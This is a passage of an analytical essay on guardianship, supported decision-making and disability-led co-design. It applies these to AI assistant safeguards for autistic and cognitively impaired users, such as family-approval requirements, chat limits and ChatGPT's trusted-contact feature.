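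Few people now openly defend the first two. Much modern law is based on the third, but the Committee objects that authorities apply it in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that nobody can reliably assess the inner workings of another person's mind. Feinberg's soft paternalism is close to this third approach because it depends on how well someone understands a choice. The Committee goes further than Feinberg, as it would let other people explain a danger but not make the decision for the person.

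The Committee wants governments to replace guardianship, in which a court gives someone else the power to decide, with supported decision-making. The disabled person chooses the supporters, who might explain a contract, help the person communicate or talk through the options. The person can refuse support, change it or end it at any time. People can also write down their wishes in advance and say when the document should take effect.

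When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the Committee says that others should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's "best interests". Suppose a man can't communicate after a stroke, and his sister has to decide whether the assistant on his tablet should read him the late football reports. If she considered only his best interests, she would probably let him sleep, but to interpret his will she would have to consider that he had stayed up for the football all his life. She could still get it wrong, and over time his tastes might come to fit her guesses, because he would hear only what she chose for him.

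Supporters can also abuse their position. The Committee requires protection against undue influence, which it recognises by signs such as fear, threats, deception or manipulation. But this protection must respect the person's right to take risks and make mistakes, an idea close to dignity of risk.

### The psychiatrists' objection

The World Psychiatric Association (WPA) considers the Committee's reading of Article 12 unconvincing and potentially very harmful. Its *Position Statement on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017) gives as examples a person with dementia who loses their savings to fraud, a delirious patient who refuses life-saving treatment, and a severely depressed person who intends to die. The WPA thinks someone else must sometimes be able to decide for such people.

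Paul Gosney, a British psychiatrist, adds that the Committee treats mental illness as if it never changed. He and Bartlett argue opposite sides in *The UK Government should withdraw from the Convention* (Gosney and Bartlett, 2019). Gosney points out that someone with schizophrenia may need hardly any support one month and be unable to decide anything the next. He argues that compulsory treatment is the only way to restore autonomy for a few people. He also cites a survey in which 64% of people who had been detained agreed that hospitals must sometimes treat patients against their wishes. The question was about patients who could decide for themselves, so the respondents apparently accepted more compulsion than Gosney, who wants it only for patients who cannot.

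Peter Bartlett, a professor of mental health law, replies that the existing system has failed disabled people for decades. In England, for example, inspectors found evidence that patients had helped to develop fewer than a third of care plans. Bartlett thinks the state should offer disabled people services they are willing to accept, as it does for everyone else. He also thinks critics of the Committee must propose something better than the existing system. This is a good argument for improving services, but it leaves open what a doctor should do when a patient refuses all of them and is about to die.

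Advance planning is a partial answer. A person with schizophrenia could write, while well, that she wants treatment during her next episode. The Committee says that others should follow such wishes when she can't communicate. That doesn't settle what they should do if she can communicate and now refuses treatment. The same problem arises when a user sets a chat limit in the afternoon and objects to it at midnight.

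Some governments side with the psychiatrists. According to the treaty database of WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, Australia declared when it ratified the convention that others may decide for a disabled person "as a last resort and subject to safeguards". Canada reserved the right to keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. In its *Concluding observations on the combined second and third periodic reports of Canada* (2025), the Committee again invited Canada to withdraw its declaration and reservation, and told it to eliminate substitute decision-making.

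Organisations of people who have used psychiatric services have defended the Committee. In 2019, an editorial in the World Psychiatric Association's journal advised governments to ignore the convention when it interfered with "a commonsense approach". In its *Open Letter to WPA* (2019), the World Network of Users and Survivors of Psychiatry called this an official call to ignore international law. It also complained that the journal had left out some people's perspectives.

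A company doesn't have to settle the argument about forced treatment to decide whether its AI assistant should make users get a relative's approval. The WPA defends substitute decision-making only with strict protections, including a hearing, a lawyer, a right of appeal and regular reviews. A user who must get a relative's approval through an assistant has none of these, so the WPA's standard is a reason to object to that requirement, at least for decisions that involve no emergency.

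### Older people with cognitive impairment

Some products already require a relative's approval. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, including dementia, used health apps, memory-training tools and companion chatbots that include generative AI. Doctors had classed the impairment as mild in 22, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. The researchers interviewed 31 of the participants and relied on family members and doctors for the other 14.

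They found five ways in which the products protected or supported users. People with mild impairment complained about all of them:

| Mechanism | Example | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint: limiting what the AI will say | A man asked if his dizziness was serious, and the AI told him to contact a doctor | A man who only wanted "a general idea" was always sent to a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding: involving another person | A man couldn't change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan | A man had to consult his family about things he could decide himself |
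| Cognitive engagement maintenance: making the user think | A man had lost his medicine, and the AI asked if he had opened a certain drawer the day before | The questions continued when a man was tired |
| Human–AI relationship regulation: limiting attachment | The AI stopped chatting and told a man to do something else | A woman listed limits on chatting among the things that made her tasks harder |
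| Risk transparency and control: explaining risks and settings | A woman's son chose which settings to turn on | A man didn't understand a notice about recording, and it made him uneasy |

The man with dizziness trusted the AI more because it wouldn't diagnose him. He also objected to consulting his family, telling the interviewer, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." He accepted a limit on what the AI claimed to know but resented having to get someone else's approval.

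Almost all the people with mild impairment described conflicts like this, as did many of those with moderate impairment. There were almost no such conflicts among people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues conclude that protective features support people with severe impairment but can restrict those with mild impairment. The evidence is much better for the claim about mild impairment. All the people with mild impairment spoke for themselves, as did nine of the 12 with moderate impairment, but none of the 11 with severe impairment did. Their carers spoke for them, and the carers generally liked the restrictions.

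Meng and colleagues used carers' accounts as evidence of what people did, not of how they felt, and they don't take the lack of complaints as proof that the products suited everyone. People with more severe impairment used the AI less and expected less from it. Some may have been unable to recognise or describe a restriction. Carers also did much of the work, so users met fewer obstacles. One carer said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows."

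One man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry about getting so little information, but it was now "just right for me". This is the best evidence in the study that a restriction can come to suit someone, because he was describing his own experience. A carer said of one woman, "She just does whatever she's told", which could describe contentment or resignation, and the carer might not know which.

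Satisfaction surveys can therefore mislead anyone testing a safeguard. As users take less part, carers answer more of the questions, so scores may improve even if the safeguard has become more restrictive. Meng and colleagues suggest also measuring how often users start a conversation, challenge a suggestion or feel in control. However, they interviewed each person only once, so they inferred the decline in users' participation by comparing people at different stages rather than following them over time.

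### What carries over to autistic adults

Most people in the study had lived for decades without an impairment, and many could expect theirs to get worse, so they were not neurodivergent adults in the sense that campaigners usually mean. Autism begins in childhood and isn't a progressive decline. An autistic woman who has never spoken had no earlier period of fluency when she could have told her family her wishes, so they have to learn her preferences from how she communicates now.

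The scale from mild to severe doesn't carry over well either. Speech is a poor guide to what an autistic person understands, and it can come and go. An autistic medical professional who teaches other clinicians about autism wrote The Transmitter's *Weaponized heterogeneity only harms the most vulnerable autistic people* while she had no access to fluent speech. An assistant that judged her ability to decide by her speech that day would get it badly wrong.

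Meng and colleagues propose that products adjust their level of protection automatically, using signs such as how long a user takes to reply. This raises a similar difficulty, because a long pause from someone with dementia may mean confusion, while an autistic user may simply be choosing her words. Their other proposal, letting users mark decisions they consider their own, would suit both groups better.

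What does carry over is that silence isn't consent and a carer's satisfaction isn't the user's. Neither point depends on what caused the disability.

### Who speaks for autistic people with high support needs

If some autistic people can't easily give their views, somebody else will claim to represent them. Parents' groups and autistic-led groups have argued about this for years.

The National Council on Severe Autism (NCSA), which parents of severely autistic people helped to launch in 2019, wants courts to be able to appoint guardians. NCSA's *Position Statement on Guardianship* calls guardianship "a fundamental protection for this vulnerable population". NCSA objects that advisers in supported decision-making have no legal supervision, which may leave a severely autistic adult open to "negligence, manipulation, coercion, and abuse". Eileen, whose son Charlie needs constant supervision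 to stay safe, told Celiberti in an interview that policies centred on self-advocacy "leave out the people who can't advocate for themselves".

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), run by autistic people, rejects the idea that anyone is "too disabled" to be a self-advocate. In *Our Motto*, it counts saying no "with your words or your actions" as self-advocacy. ASAN writes of guardianship, "We believe this is wrong."

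Parents of autistic people are on both sides of this dispute. *New group faces backlash over its goals for severe autism* (Opar, 2019) quotes Shannon Des Roches Rosa, whose autistic son needs a lot of support, as saying that the National Council on Severe Autism (NCSA) was "not on our kids' side; they're on the parents' side." Carol Greenburg, who is autistic and has a partially speaking son, planned to help him find a home of his choice. Amy Lutz, the NCSA's secretary, said the group didn't represent people who could advocate for themselves. She was worried about adults who hit themselves in the face until their retinas detach.

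Some parents want a separate category, "profound autism", so that more able people don't speak for their children. In The Transmitter, a parent who served on a Lancet commission that backed the term wrote that it covers close to half of autistic people. Opar puts the share with severe autism at about 30%, so the definitions evidently differ. ASAN (2022) opposes splitting autism into several diagnoses but asks for research on services for people with the greatest support needs. The autistic clinician in The Transmitter fears that a split would cut people with those needs off from what other autistic people have learned.

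Both sides have a point about representation. A mother who has dressed her son every day for twenty years can recognise a sign of pain that no autistic stranger would notice. But she has her own interests, such as a night's sleep, and may not notice when she is putting them first. An autistic campaigner may understand why a sudden change to an assistant's voice is unbearable, but know nothing about her son.

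Their positions are also closer than their slogans suggest. The NCSA says courts should not appoint guardians for people who can make informed decisions, or should at least strictly limit the guardians' powers. It also says guardians must consider a person's preferences. ASAN agrees that some people need a great deal of help to make choices. The UN Committee partly answers the NCSA's worry about unsupervised advisers by saying outsiders must be able to challenge a supporter who isn't following the person's wishes. AAIDD, an American association for intellectual and developmental disabilities, takes a position between the two. It presumes that every adult is competent and wants them all to have access to support in making decisions, but accepts that the law may sometimes limit a person's autonomy, in the least restrictive way and with due process.

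They would still disagree about a non-speaking autistic man of 24 who listens to an assistant reading train timetables until two in the morning and pushes his father's hand away when he tries to take the tablet. ASAN would count the push as a decision. A guardian of the kind the NCSA supports would consider it but could still take the tablet so that the son slept. The Committee's approach favours the son, since he has made his wishes clear. But if he also loves his morning swim and is miserable whenever he is too tired to go, his father could say that taking the tablet follows one of his son's preferences over another. The father might be right, and he could test this by starting the timetables earlier before he took anything away.

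Groups that disagree about such cases can still agree on how officials should treat them. Autism Policy and Politics' *Major Autism Organizations Criticize IACC Process* (2026) reproduces a joint statement from American autism and disability organisations that admit they regularly disagree. The organisations objected that the federal autism committee had approved its strategic plan without properly considering public comments. Several committee members said they received the last 4,100 pages of comments, nearly half the total, only the day before they met.

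### Pennsylvania's guidance and ChatGPT's trusted contact

Two measures now bring another person into an adult's use of AI in the United States. In *AI Companions*, Pennsylvania's Office of Developmental Programs (ODP) advises people with intellectual disabilities and their carers about companion bots. In May 2026, OpenAI launched a ChatGPT feature that lets any adult name someone for the company to alert if that adult seems to be in serious danger of harming themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the feature, and its help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, gives the details.

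| | Pennsylvania's guidance | ChatGPT's trusted contact |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the other person? | Nobody; the advice is for whoever already cares for the user | The user, and the contact must accept within a week |
| What does that person see? | Whatever appears when they use the bot together; there is no rule about private chats | A short notice that suicide came up in a worrying way, without any transcript |
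| Can the user withdraw? | The guidance doesn't say | Yes, at any time, and so can the contact |

ODP warns that people with intellectual disabilities and autism may trust a bot too much, miss its mistakes, or become dependent on it. This defines vulnerability by group, though ODP also says it is committed to expanding disabled people's access to technology. It gives carers mild advice, which is to use the bot with the person, talk about what the bot can't do, and teach the person to set time limits with the device's controls.

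Much of this could be supported decision-making, particularly if the user sets the limits. But ODP doesn't tell carers to ask before sitting down beside someone, or say what to do if the person wants to chat alone. The carer may pay for the phone and know the password, so they are likely to win any disagreement. ODP could largely fix this by adding that adults may keep their chats private and turn down help. The Committee requires supporters to respect privacy and the right to refuse support.

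ChatGPT's trusted contact comes much closer to what the Committee wants, and unlike the emergency contact in China's rules on humanlike AI, it is optional. When automated systems detect a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send the notice. OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. The contact gets no control over the account, so if the user says he is fine and she disagrees, she can call for help but can't restrict what he does on ChatGPT.

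Since the user has agreed to this in advance, it mostly fails Dworkin's second condition for paternalism. The consent is weaker if the user changes his mind during a crisis. He could remove his contact after ChatGPT warns him, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement or on the help page whether this would stop the notice. If it did, someone determined to die could switch the protection off. If it didn't, OpenAI would be enforcing the user's earlier choice. Many users might want that, but they should know about it when they sign up.

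The user also has no say in what triggers the alert. Under the Committee's approach to advance planning, the person decides when a plan takes effect, whereas OpenAI's systems and reviewers decide when to notify a contact. An autistic man who often discusses death in a flat, factual way might want a higher threshold, or want his sister to text him instead of phoning. He can ask her to text, and OpenAI recommends talking to the contact beforehand, but he can't change the threshold. OpenAI credits clinicians, researchers and mental health organisations for guidance on the feature, but names no disability-led organisation.

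OpenAI also can't easily tell whether the user chose freely. A carer who runs someone's account could enter his own name and accept the invitation. He would learn little from the notices, but he might be the person the user most needs to get away from. Other users have nobody to name. The Committee expects governments to help isolated people find supporters and to provide a way to check who those supporters are.

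## What participatory design projects have changed

OpenAI and Anthropic name no disability-led organisation among the people they consulted about their safeguards. Anyone who thinks disabled people have a right to take part will object to that whatever the results. Some critics also predict that a safeguard works better when the people it affects have helped design it. Milton's double empathy problem, for example, implies that non-autistic experts working alone will often misjudge what autistic people mean.

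Most of the evidence comes from health care, where researchers have redesigned several tools with autistic adults. The participants made changes that the original designers had apparently not considered. It is much less certain that these changes prevent harm, because most of the projects measured whether people found the new version clear, satisfying or easy to use.

### A suicide questionnaire that autistic adults misread

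Psychologists often use the four-question Suicidal Behaviours Questionnaire-Revised (SBQ-R) in research on the general population. Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement Properties of the Suicidal Behaviour Questionnaire-Revised in Autistic Adults*, gave it to 188 autistic adults and 183 other adults, and asked 15 of the autistic adults to think aloud while they filled it in. All four questions caused problems. Cassidy, Bradley and colleagues (2021) then published a new version, the SBQ-ASC, in *Development and validation of the suicidal behaviours questionnaire*.

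| Original question | What went wrong | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever thought about or attempted suicide? | The choices jumped from "a brief passing thought" to having a plan | Adds a choice for serious thoughts without a plan |
| How often have you thought about it in the past year? | The highest choice was "5 or more times", which one person said "doesn't seem a lot" | Choices go up to once a day or more, and a new question covers how long the thoughts last |
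| Have you ever told someone you were going to do it, or might? | Some people had nobody to tell, and others disliked the phrase "commit suicide" because suicide isn't a crime | Separates thoughts, future attempts and past attempts, and offers optional questions about why someone told nobody |
| How likely are you to attempt suicide someday? | "Someday" could mean "next week or thirty years from now" | Covers how likely the person is to act on intense thoughts when they have them, with a picture such as a thermometer to help |

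Eleven of the 15 had difficulty with the last question, more than with any other. Yet in the survey, autistic adults' answers to it matched their answers to the rest of the form more closely than other adults' answers did. Perhaps they based their predictions on what they had done in the past. Complaints about a question's wording therefore don't prove that the question is uninformative.

The third question had the opposite problem. Telling someone was a slightly weaker sign of being suicidal among autistic adults, but the difference disappeared in a stricter test. The better evidence against the question comes from the interviews, in which people said they had been suicidal and had no one to tell.

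Autistic people joined clinicians and researchers in focus groups to list likely problems with the original form. Nine autistic people gave interviews about the new wording, and 251 people who were autistic or awaiting assessment rated it. Cassidy and colleagues call this co-production, but the researchers seem to have had the final say over the questions. That is closer to consultation than to partnership on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

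They tested the result on 308 autistic adults, 113 who suspected they were autistic, and 268 others. Together, the first two groups rated its clarity 83 out of 100 on average, and those who filled it in again two weeks later scored about the same. With the recommended cut-off, the form correctly flagged 82% of those who had attempted suicide and wrongly flagged 19% of those who had not. (The paper's text gives the first figure as 88%, which seems to be a different statistic from the same analysis.) This accuracy comes partly from the scoring itself, because anyone who reports an attempt gets four points for that answer alone.

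It is harder to show that the new form is better than the old one. Scores on the two forms had a correlation of .88, so they rank autistic people in nearly the same order. The researchers had predicted that the new form's scores would be more closely related to autistic traits and masking than the old form's, but the differences were not statistically significant. The new form's scores were more closely related to anxiety.

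The researchers also expected suicide attempts without a plan to be more common among autistic people, because some interviewees had described them, but they found no significant difference among survey participants who had attempted suicide. The new answer choice for serious suicidal thoughts without a plan is still worth having, since 13% of the autistic and possibly autistic adults chose it, though 15% of the other participants did too.

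The finding that matters most for AI assistants came from the optional questions. Among people who had never told anyone that they were suicidal, 29% of the autistic and possibly autistic adults hadn't known how to express their thoughts, compared with 10% of the others. Fear of the consequences for themselves had stopped 30% of the first group and 12% of the second. An assistant that may alert a relative gives such people one more consequence to fear, so its maker has a particular reason to explain beforehand exactly what will happen.

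A company could not simply build the SBQ-ASC into its detector. Cassidy and colleagues developed it for research and warn against using it to predict who will attempt suicide, because short questionnaires do this badly. British clinical guidelines tell clinicians not to use them for that purpose. The form is meant for autistic people without an intellectual disability, and most of the people who tested it were women diagnosed as adults.

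### Safety plans without "reasons for living"

A safety plan is a short document that someone prepares, usually with a helper, for times when they feel suicidal. The standard version, by the American psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, has six steps:

1. Recognise the warning signs.
2. Try ways of coping alone.
3. Go to people or places that help.
4. Ask family or friends for support.
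5. Contact professionals.
6. Make the surroundings safer.

*Adapting safety plans for autistic adults with involvement from the autism community* (Goodwin, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that linked safety plans to a 43% reduction in suicidal behaviour among adults who had come to hospital in suicidal distress or after an attempt. But nobody had tested the plans specifically with autistic adults, and some of the usual advice, such as phoning a friend, could make an autistic person more anxious.

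Goodwin and colleagues showed a draft plan to focus groups of 15 autistic adults, five mothers of autistic adults, and ten people who worked in support services. Eight autistic adults then made a plan with a supporter and described the experience a month later. A steering committee of autistic adults advised throughout on ethics, documents and how to interpret the findings, and some members of the research team were autistic themselves. This gave autistic people more influence than they apparently had over the questionnaire, although the committee still only advised.

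The biggest change was to the plan's section on "reasons for living", which is now headed "What is important to me?" Some autistic participants thought the original section showed a complete misunderstanding of their lives. One said that being told about reasons they already knew caused "double disappointment", and another thought that discussing those reasons could lead to a decision to die.

The participants' other requests were more practical:

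- The plan gives examples of what to write, because some people couldn't think of anything when faced with an empty box.
- It comes with a pack of aids, such as scales and pictures, for people who find it hard to identify their emotions.
- It has space to note when each contact is available, who may see the plan and where to keep it.
- People can choose the layout and complete the sections in any order, over several sessions if they need to.

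Participants also wanted help from someone they trusted, who wouldn't assume that everybody needs more company. One said that being with other people would be "an absolute nightmare". OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI could rest on the same assumption.

Participants wanted to make the plan when they were well, because some lose the ability to explain themselves in a crisis. As one put it, "Someone asks you something you can't tell them". This is a serious problem for any safeguard that asks users how they feel only after it detects danger. An assistant could offer to help with a plan while the user is well, but a system that only detects danger would not prompt that offer.

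### What the safety-plan trial found

*Feasibility and acceptability of autism adapted safety plans* (Rodgers, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot trial with 49 autistic adults who had recently harmed themselves or been suicidal. The researchers randomly assigned 25 to make an adapted safety plan in addition to their usual care, and 24 to usual care alone. The pilot mainly tested whether a larger trial would be practical.

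| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Completing a plan | Everyone in the plan group who stayed in contact |
| Still in the trial after six months, both groups | 95% |
| How closely supporters followed the method, in five recorded sessions | 91% for content, 94% for therapeutic elements |
| Satisfied with the plan | 13 of the 19 who answered (68%) |
| Rated the plan as usable | 9 of the 22 who answered (41%) |
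| Likelihood of acting on intense suicidal thoughts, from 0 to 5, at the start and after six months | With a plan: 2.95, then 2.95. Without: 2.88, then 3.00 |

The first three results show that autistic adults at high risk will make a plan and stay in a study about it, which some ethics committees might have doubted. The satisfaction figure is less impressive than it looks because it leaves out six of the 25 people in the plan group, who didn't answer. Of all 25, 52% said they were satisfied.

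The usability result is disappointing for a tool that autistic people had helped to redesign. Rodgers and colleagues reply that the scale gives higher scores to products people can use quickly and by themselves, whereas participants wanted time and a trusted helper. That is a fair criticism of using the scale to assess how people make the plan. But someone in a crisis at night may have to use the plan alone, and ease of use matters a great deal then.

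There is no evidence yet that the plans reduce harm. People's estimates of how likely they were to act on suicidal thoughts hardly changed in either group. Three people with plans had a serious adverse event during the trial, compared with five without, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance. The researchers judged that none of these events resulted from taking part. They did not design the trial to detect an effect on suicide or self-harm, so its results don't show that the plans fail either.

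Even a large benefit would not have shown that the autistic participants' changes were responsible for it, because the comparison group received usual care rather than the standard safety plan, which might have worked just as well. An American trial has a similar limitation. It compares a plan tailored to autistic people with the same plan plus follow-up contacts, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Autistic Adults and Other Stakeholders Engage Together*, so it will show whether the contacts help but not whether the tailoring does. A registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2022) gives November 2027 as the expected completion date.

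The adapted plan takes longer, and Rodgers and colleagues accept that busy clinicians, especially in emergency departments, may prefer the original. A safeguard that suits people better could therefore reach fewer of them. The project's final synopsis, *Adapted safety plans to address self harm and suicide behaviours* (2025), suggests offering the plan through an app or website. This would save time but wouldn't provide the trusted person many participants considered essential.

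Other suicide research with autistic people is at a similar stage. Orr, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *The effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and experiences of interventions to reduce suicidality*, found only 27 relevant studies, several of them unfinished. The completed randomised trials had between 23 and 123 participants. The reviewers assessed the quality of three trials under their criteria for randomised studies, and in all three, many participants did not keep to the treatment. No one has yet properly tested whether participation prevents suicides.

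The trial excluded people with current psychotic symptoms, so it has little bearing on crises like Jacob Irwin's, where the user is convinced that nothing is wrong.

### A report that tells doctors what a patient needs

The health project that came closest to sharing power was AASPIRE, the Academic Autism Spectrum Partnership in Research and Education, which began in the United States. MedPath's *Health System Integration of Tools to Improve Primary Care for Autistic Adults* describes it as a group of academics, autistic adults, healthcare providers and supporters. The group uses community-based participatory research, in which community members work as partners in a study instead of only answering its questions. If the autistic members could block a decision, the project qualifies as partnership on Arnstein's ladder.

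AASPIRE made an online toolkit for autistic adults and their doctors. Its central part is the Autism Healthcare Accommodations Tool. A patient answers questions about what helps and what gets in the way, and the tool turns the answers into a personal report for the doctor. The patient might use the report to ask for written instructions or extra time to answer.

The autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed wanted a similar form for AI assistants, where they could enter their own traits. AASPIRE's version leaves the reader less to guess than telling an assistant "I am autistic" does. It also calls for the doctor to behave differently without restricting the patient, so even someone who distrusts special protection could accept it.

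In *The Development and Evaluation of an Online Healthcare Toolkit for Autistic Adults*, Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues (2016) tested the toolkit. Of the doctors they surveyed, 97% had read the patient's report, and 82% found it moderately or very useful. *A realist review of health passports for Autistic adults*, which covers documents that tell health staff about a person's needs, reports that after using the toolkit, autistic adults felt more able to manage their healthcare, faced fewer barriers to it and were more satisfied with their appointments.

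This is better evidence than a high score for clarity, because barriers to healthcare can do real damage. But *Spread tools*, a review of healthcare toolkits, classes the evaluation as a before-and-after study, with 259 patients and 51 providers. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how many patients would have improved anyway, as people often do if they seek help when things are going badly. The doctors who took part may also have been unusually interested in autism. The results are based on patients' own accounts of their care rather than measurements of their health.

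The review of health passports adds that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the report rather than the rest of the toolkit. It still rates this study the highest in quality of its 13 sources, only four of which contained any figures on outcomes.

### What AI designers assume when nobody corrects them

Research on AI offers more evidence about excluding neurodivergent people than about including them. Some of the AI creators whom Rizvi and colleagues interviewed made neurotypical assumptions about which behaviours distinguish a human from a bot, and repeated them in their products. This matters because people have often insulted autistic people by comparing them to robots. If a designer removed short, literal replies from a chatbot because they sounded mechanical, some autistic users would lose a style they find easy to follow, and everyone else would get another hint that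 people who talk that way are less human.

The interviews show what designers believed, but not how their products affected anyone. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) gives a more concrete example from studies of robots for autistic people. Most of the research teams had not involved autistic people in design, and nearly a fifth had not sought their views at any stage. Only 13.9% of the studies used robots that did not resemble humans, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer such robots, and a team could have learned this by asking.

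Rizvi also describes a small participatory project on labelling. Companies train and test many AI systems on examples labelled by hand, so whoever designs the labels influences what the system treats as harmful. Rizvi's team asked annotators to mark anti-autistic language in sentences from Reddit, then brought them together in a co-design session, where they simplified the labels.

The annotators had real influence over the labels, but they disagreed strongly about some sentences, and in a preliminary study they had trouble agreeing even with their own earlier answers. Clinicians also disagreed about what made a good reply when OpenAI consulted them. There is no reason to expect the people affected by a safeguard to be unanimous, so someone still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

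### When the public wrote rules for an AI model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. Anthropic's researchers edited the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained an experimental model on it.

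The organisers chose participants to reflect the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but not by disability. A sample that size must have included disabled people, but the results don't show how they voted. Even so, one of the public's rules was that the model should prefer replies that were accessible to disabled people and understanding of them.

Anthropic compared the public's model with one trained on the company's own constitution. The two did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model gave less biased answers in all nine areas of a social bias test, including disability. The lower bias was not evidence that disabled users would come to less harm.

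The experiment affected Anthropic's products, at least for a while. In 2024, the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the experiment for it. But the decision was Anthropic's, and the participants could not make it adopt their other rules. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with the current constitution, and its announcement did not mention a public vote.

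A public vote is also a poor way to design protection for a minority. If 2% of 1,000 voters are autistic, autistic people have only 20 votes. A rule about accessibility can still win because most people think it sounds fair, but a rule against asking "Are you all right?" after every blunt message might fail because most voters would find the question kind.

### Safeguards for AI assistants

No published project appears to have had neurodivergent users co-design the safeguards of a general-purpose AI assistant. The nearest is a workshop that Kaitlyn Underwood of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill held with neurodivergent college students. They said they used chatbots to plan, to start tasks and to break down large amounts of information. Together they and Underwood wrote five recommendations. Chatbots should:

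- promote learning instead of doing the work for people
- add to users' social connections without becoming one themselves
- be a starting point for finding mental health resources
- tell users directly which privacy settings are in place
- offer guidance on social nuances and help with planning and organisation

The workshop produced only recommendations, so there was no working safeguard to test for acceptability or harm. The students had direct experience of the problem but no control over any product. Other neurodivergent users might reject some of the students' advice, particularly the eight people in Giri and colleagues' interviews who used AI in place of human contact.

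The second recommendation closely resembles OpenAI's "Respect real-world ties" rule, so co-design might leave some safeguards mostly unchanged. But a panel of neurodivergent users with the power to decide might let adults opt out of the rule, which OpenAI does not allow.

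## How safeguards for neurodivergent users could be co-designed

Published methods cover much of the process of co-designing a safeguard for an AI assistant. Suppose OpenAI agreed to co-design a new version of one small safeguard, its sample reply to a user who says they like talking to AI more than to "real people". Nobody has run the whole process, so any step below without a named source is a proposal.

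### What to change in the reply and what to keep

OpenAI published the reply to show how it teaches its models to encourage contact with other people. ChatGPT thanks the user and says it is there to "add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It says that real people can surprise and challenge the user, and that the user deserves "connection with others too". Then it asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier or better.

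An autistic user might object to everything in the reply except the question. It recommends being surprised to someone who likes conversations to be predictable, and who may not have had many good things from other people. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), a participant on the autism spectrum said that people "would judge me for how much I overshare", and that some things felt safer to share with AI. A user like that could easily take the reply as another judgement.

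ChatGPT also corrects something the user didn't say. People interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) used chatbots to supplement their human relationships, not to replace them. A 51-year-old man valued ChatGPT because no human would put up with someone who kept asking "But why?" *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 13 people who had relationships with AI companions. Eight mentioned, without being asked, that they had ADHD or were autistic, and five of the 13 had human partners. These interviews show that a person can prefer AI for some conversations without being isolated, but they can't show how common such arrangements are, because the team recruited through companion communities and TikTok.

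A clinician might reply that users don't always notice when AI goes from supplementing human relationships to replacing them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) suggests that this can happen gradually, as those relationships start to seem like too much work. One participant said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) said that depending on chatbots was "hindering my ability to seek help from friends, family, or professionals". The person who prefers AI may also have been bullied that morning, or be thinking about suicide, and a clinician would want the assistant to give them a chance to say so.

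Both might accept a reply that kept the question and dropped the advice, but the question could still be better. AASPIRE, the research partnership that made the healthcare toolkit for autistic adults, has found that some autistic people struggle with open-ended questions. *The AASPIRE practice-based guidelines for the inclusion of autistic adults in research* (Nicolaidis, Raymaker and colleagues, 2019) recommends concrete questions that make clear what kind of answer the asker wants. A first draft of the new reply might be: "Is that because I'm easier to follow, because people have treated you badly, or for another reason? You can skip this question." The group redesigning the reply should feel free to discard this draft.

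### Who takes part

In *Understood*, Zhang, Li and Li (2025) designed a headset tool that helps people with ADHD follow conversations. They interviewed four clinicians and 12 adults with ADHD separately, then held a workshop where clinicians, researchers and people with ADHD worked on the design together. OpenAI could reasonably recruit a group of the same size, with 12 neurodivergent adults, most of them autistic, and four clinicians. Holding separate interviews first would let the neurodivergent adults describe their experience before they heard a psychiatrist's opinion of it.

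The 12 shouldn't be a random sample of autistic people. Nicolaidis and colleagues point out that nobody picks academic partners at random, and that picking autistic partners this way devalues their expertise. AASPIRE looked for particular kinds of experience, and had to make a special effort to find people of colour and people who lived in group homes or had high support needs. For this reply, the group would need people who rely on an assistant happily and people who think they came to rely on one too much.

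A co-design group would also need people who dislike the product, because a group of enthusiasts might remove every obstacle to using it more. Some autistic people refuse to use ChatGPT on moral grounds. They could take part by reading printed conversations instead of opening an account.

People who don't speak are the easiest to leave out of co-design. *A comprehensive mapping review of participatory autism research over a 22-year period* (Tan, den Houting and colleagues, 2026) found 382 studies that described themselves as participatory or reported involving the community. Only six involved autistic people with complex support needs, a category that includes people who speak little or not at all. Including them is possible, as AASPIRE has had partners with limited spoken language. *Communication in Autistic Adults* lets people take part alone, with a supporter they trust, or with help from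 research staff. It accepts answers from someone else only when an adult can't report for themselves.

Nicolaidis and colleagues distinguish a supporter, who helps a person answer, from a proxy, who answers for them. They also give supporters a separate place to record their own opinions. In the OpenAI group, a proxy could describe how a person uses an assistant but couldn't vote. This leaves some people without a vote, which is a real loss, but a vote cast by a proxy, such as a father, would still be the proxy's own.

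No one should have to pass a test of mental capacity because they are autistic. Nicolaidis and colleagues call such a requirement discrimination. When it isn't clear whether someone understands what they are agreeing to, the researchers suggest explaining it accessibly and then asking a few yes-or-no questions about what taking part involves, what the risks are and whether the person can refuse.

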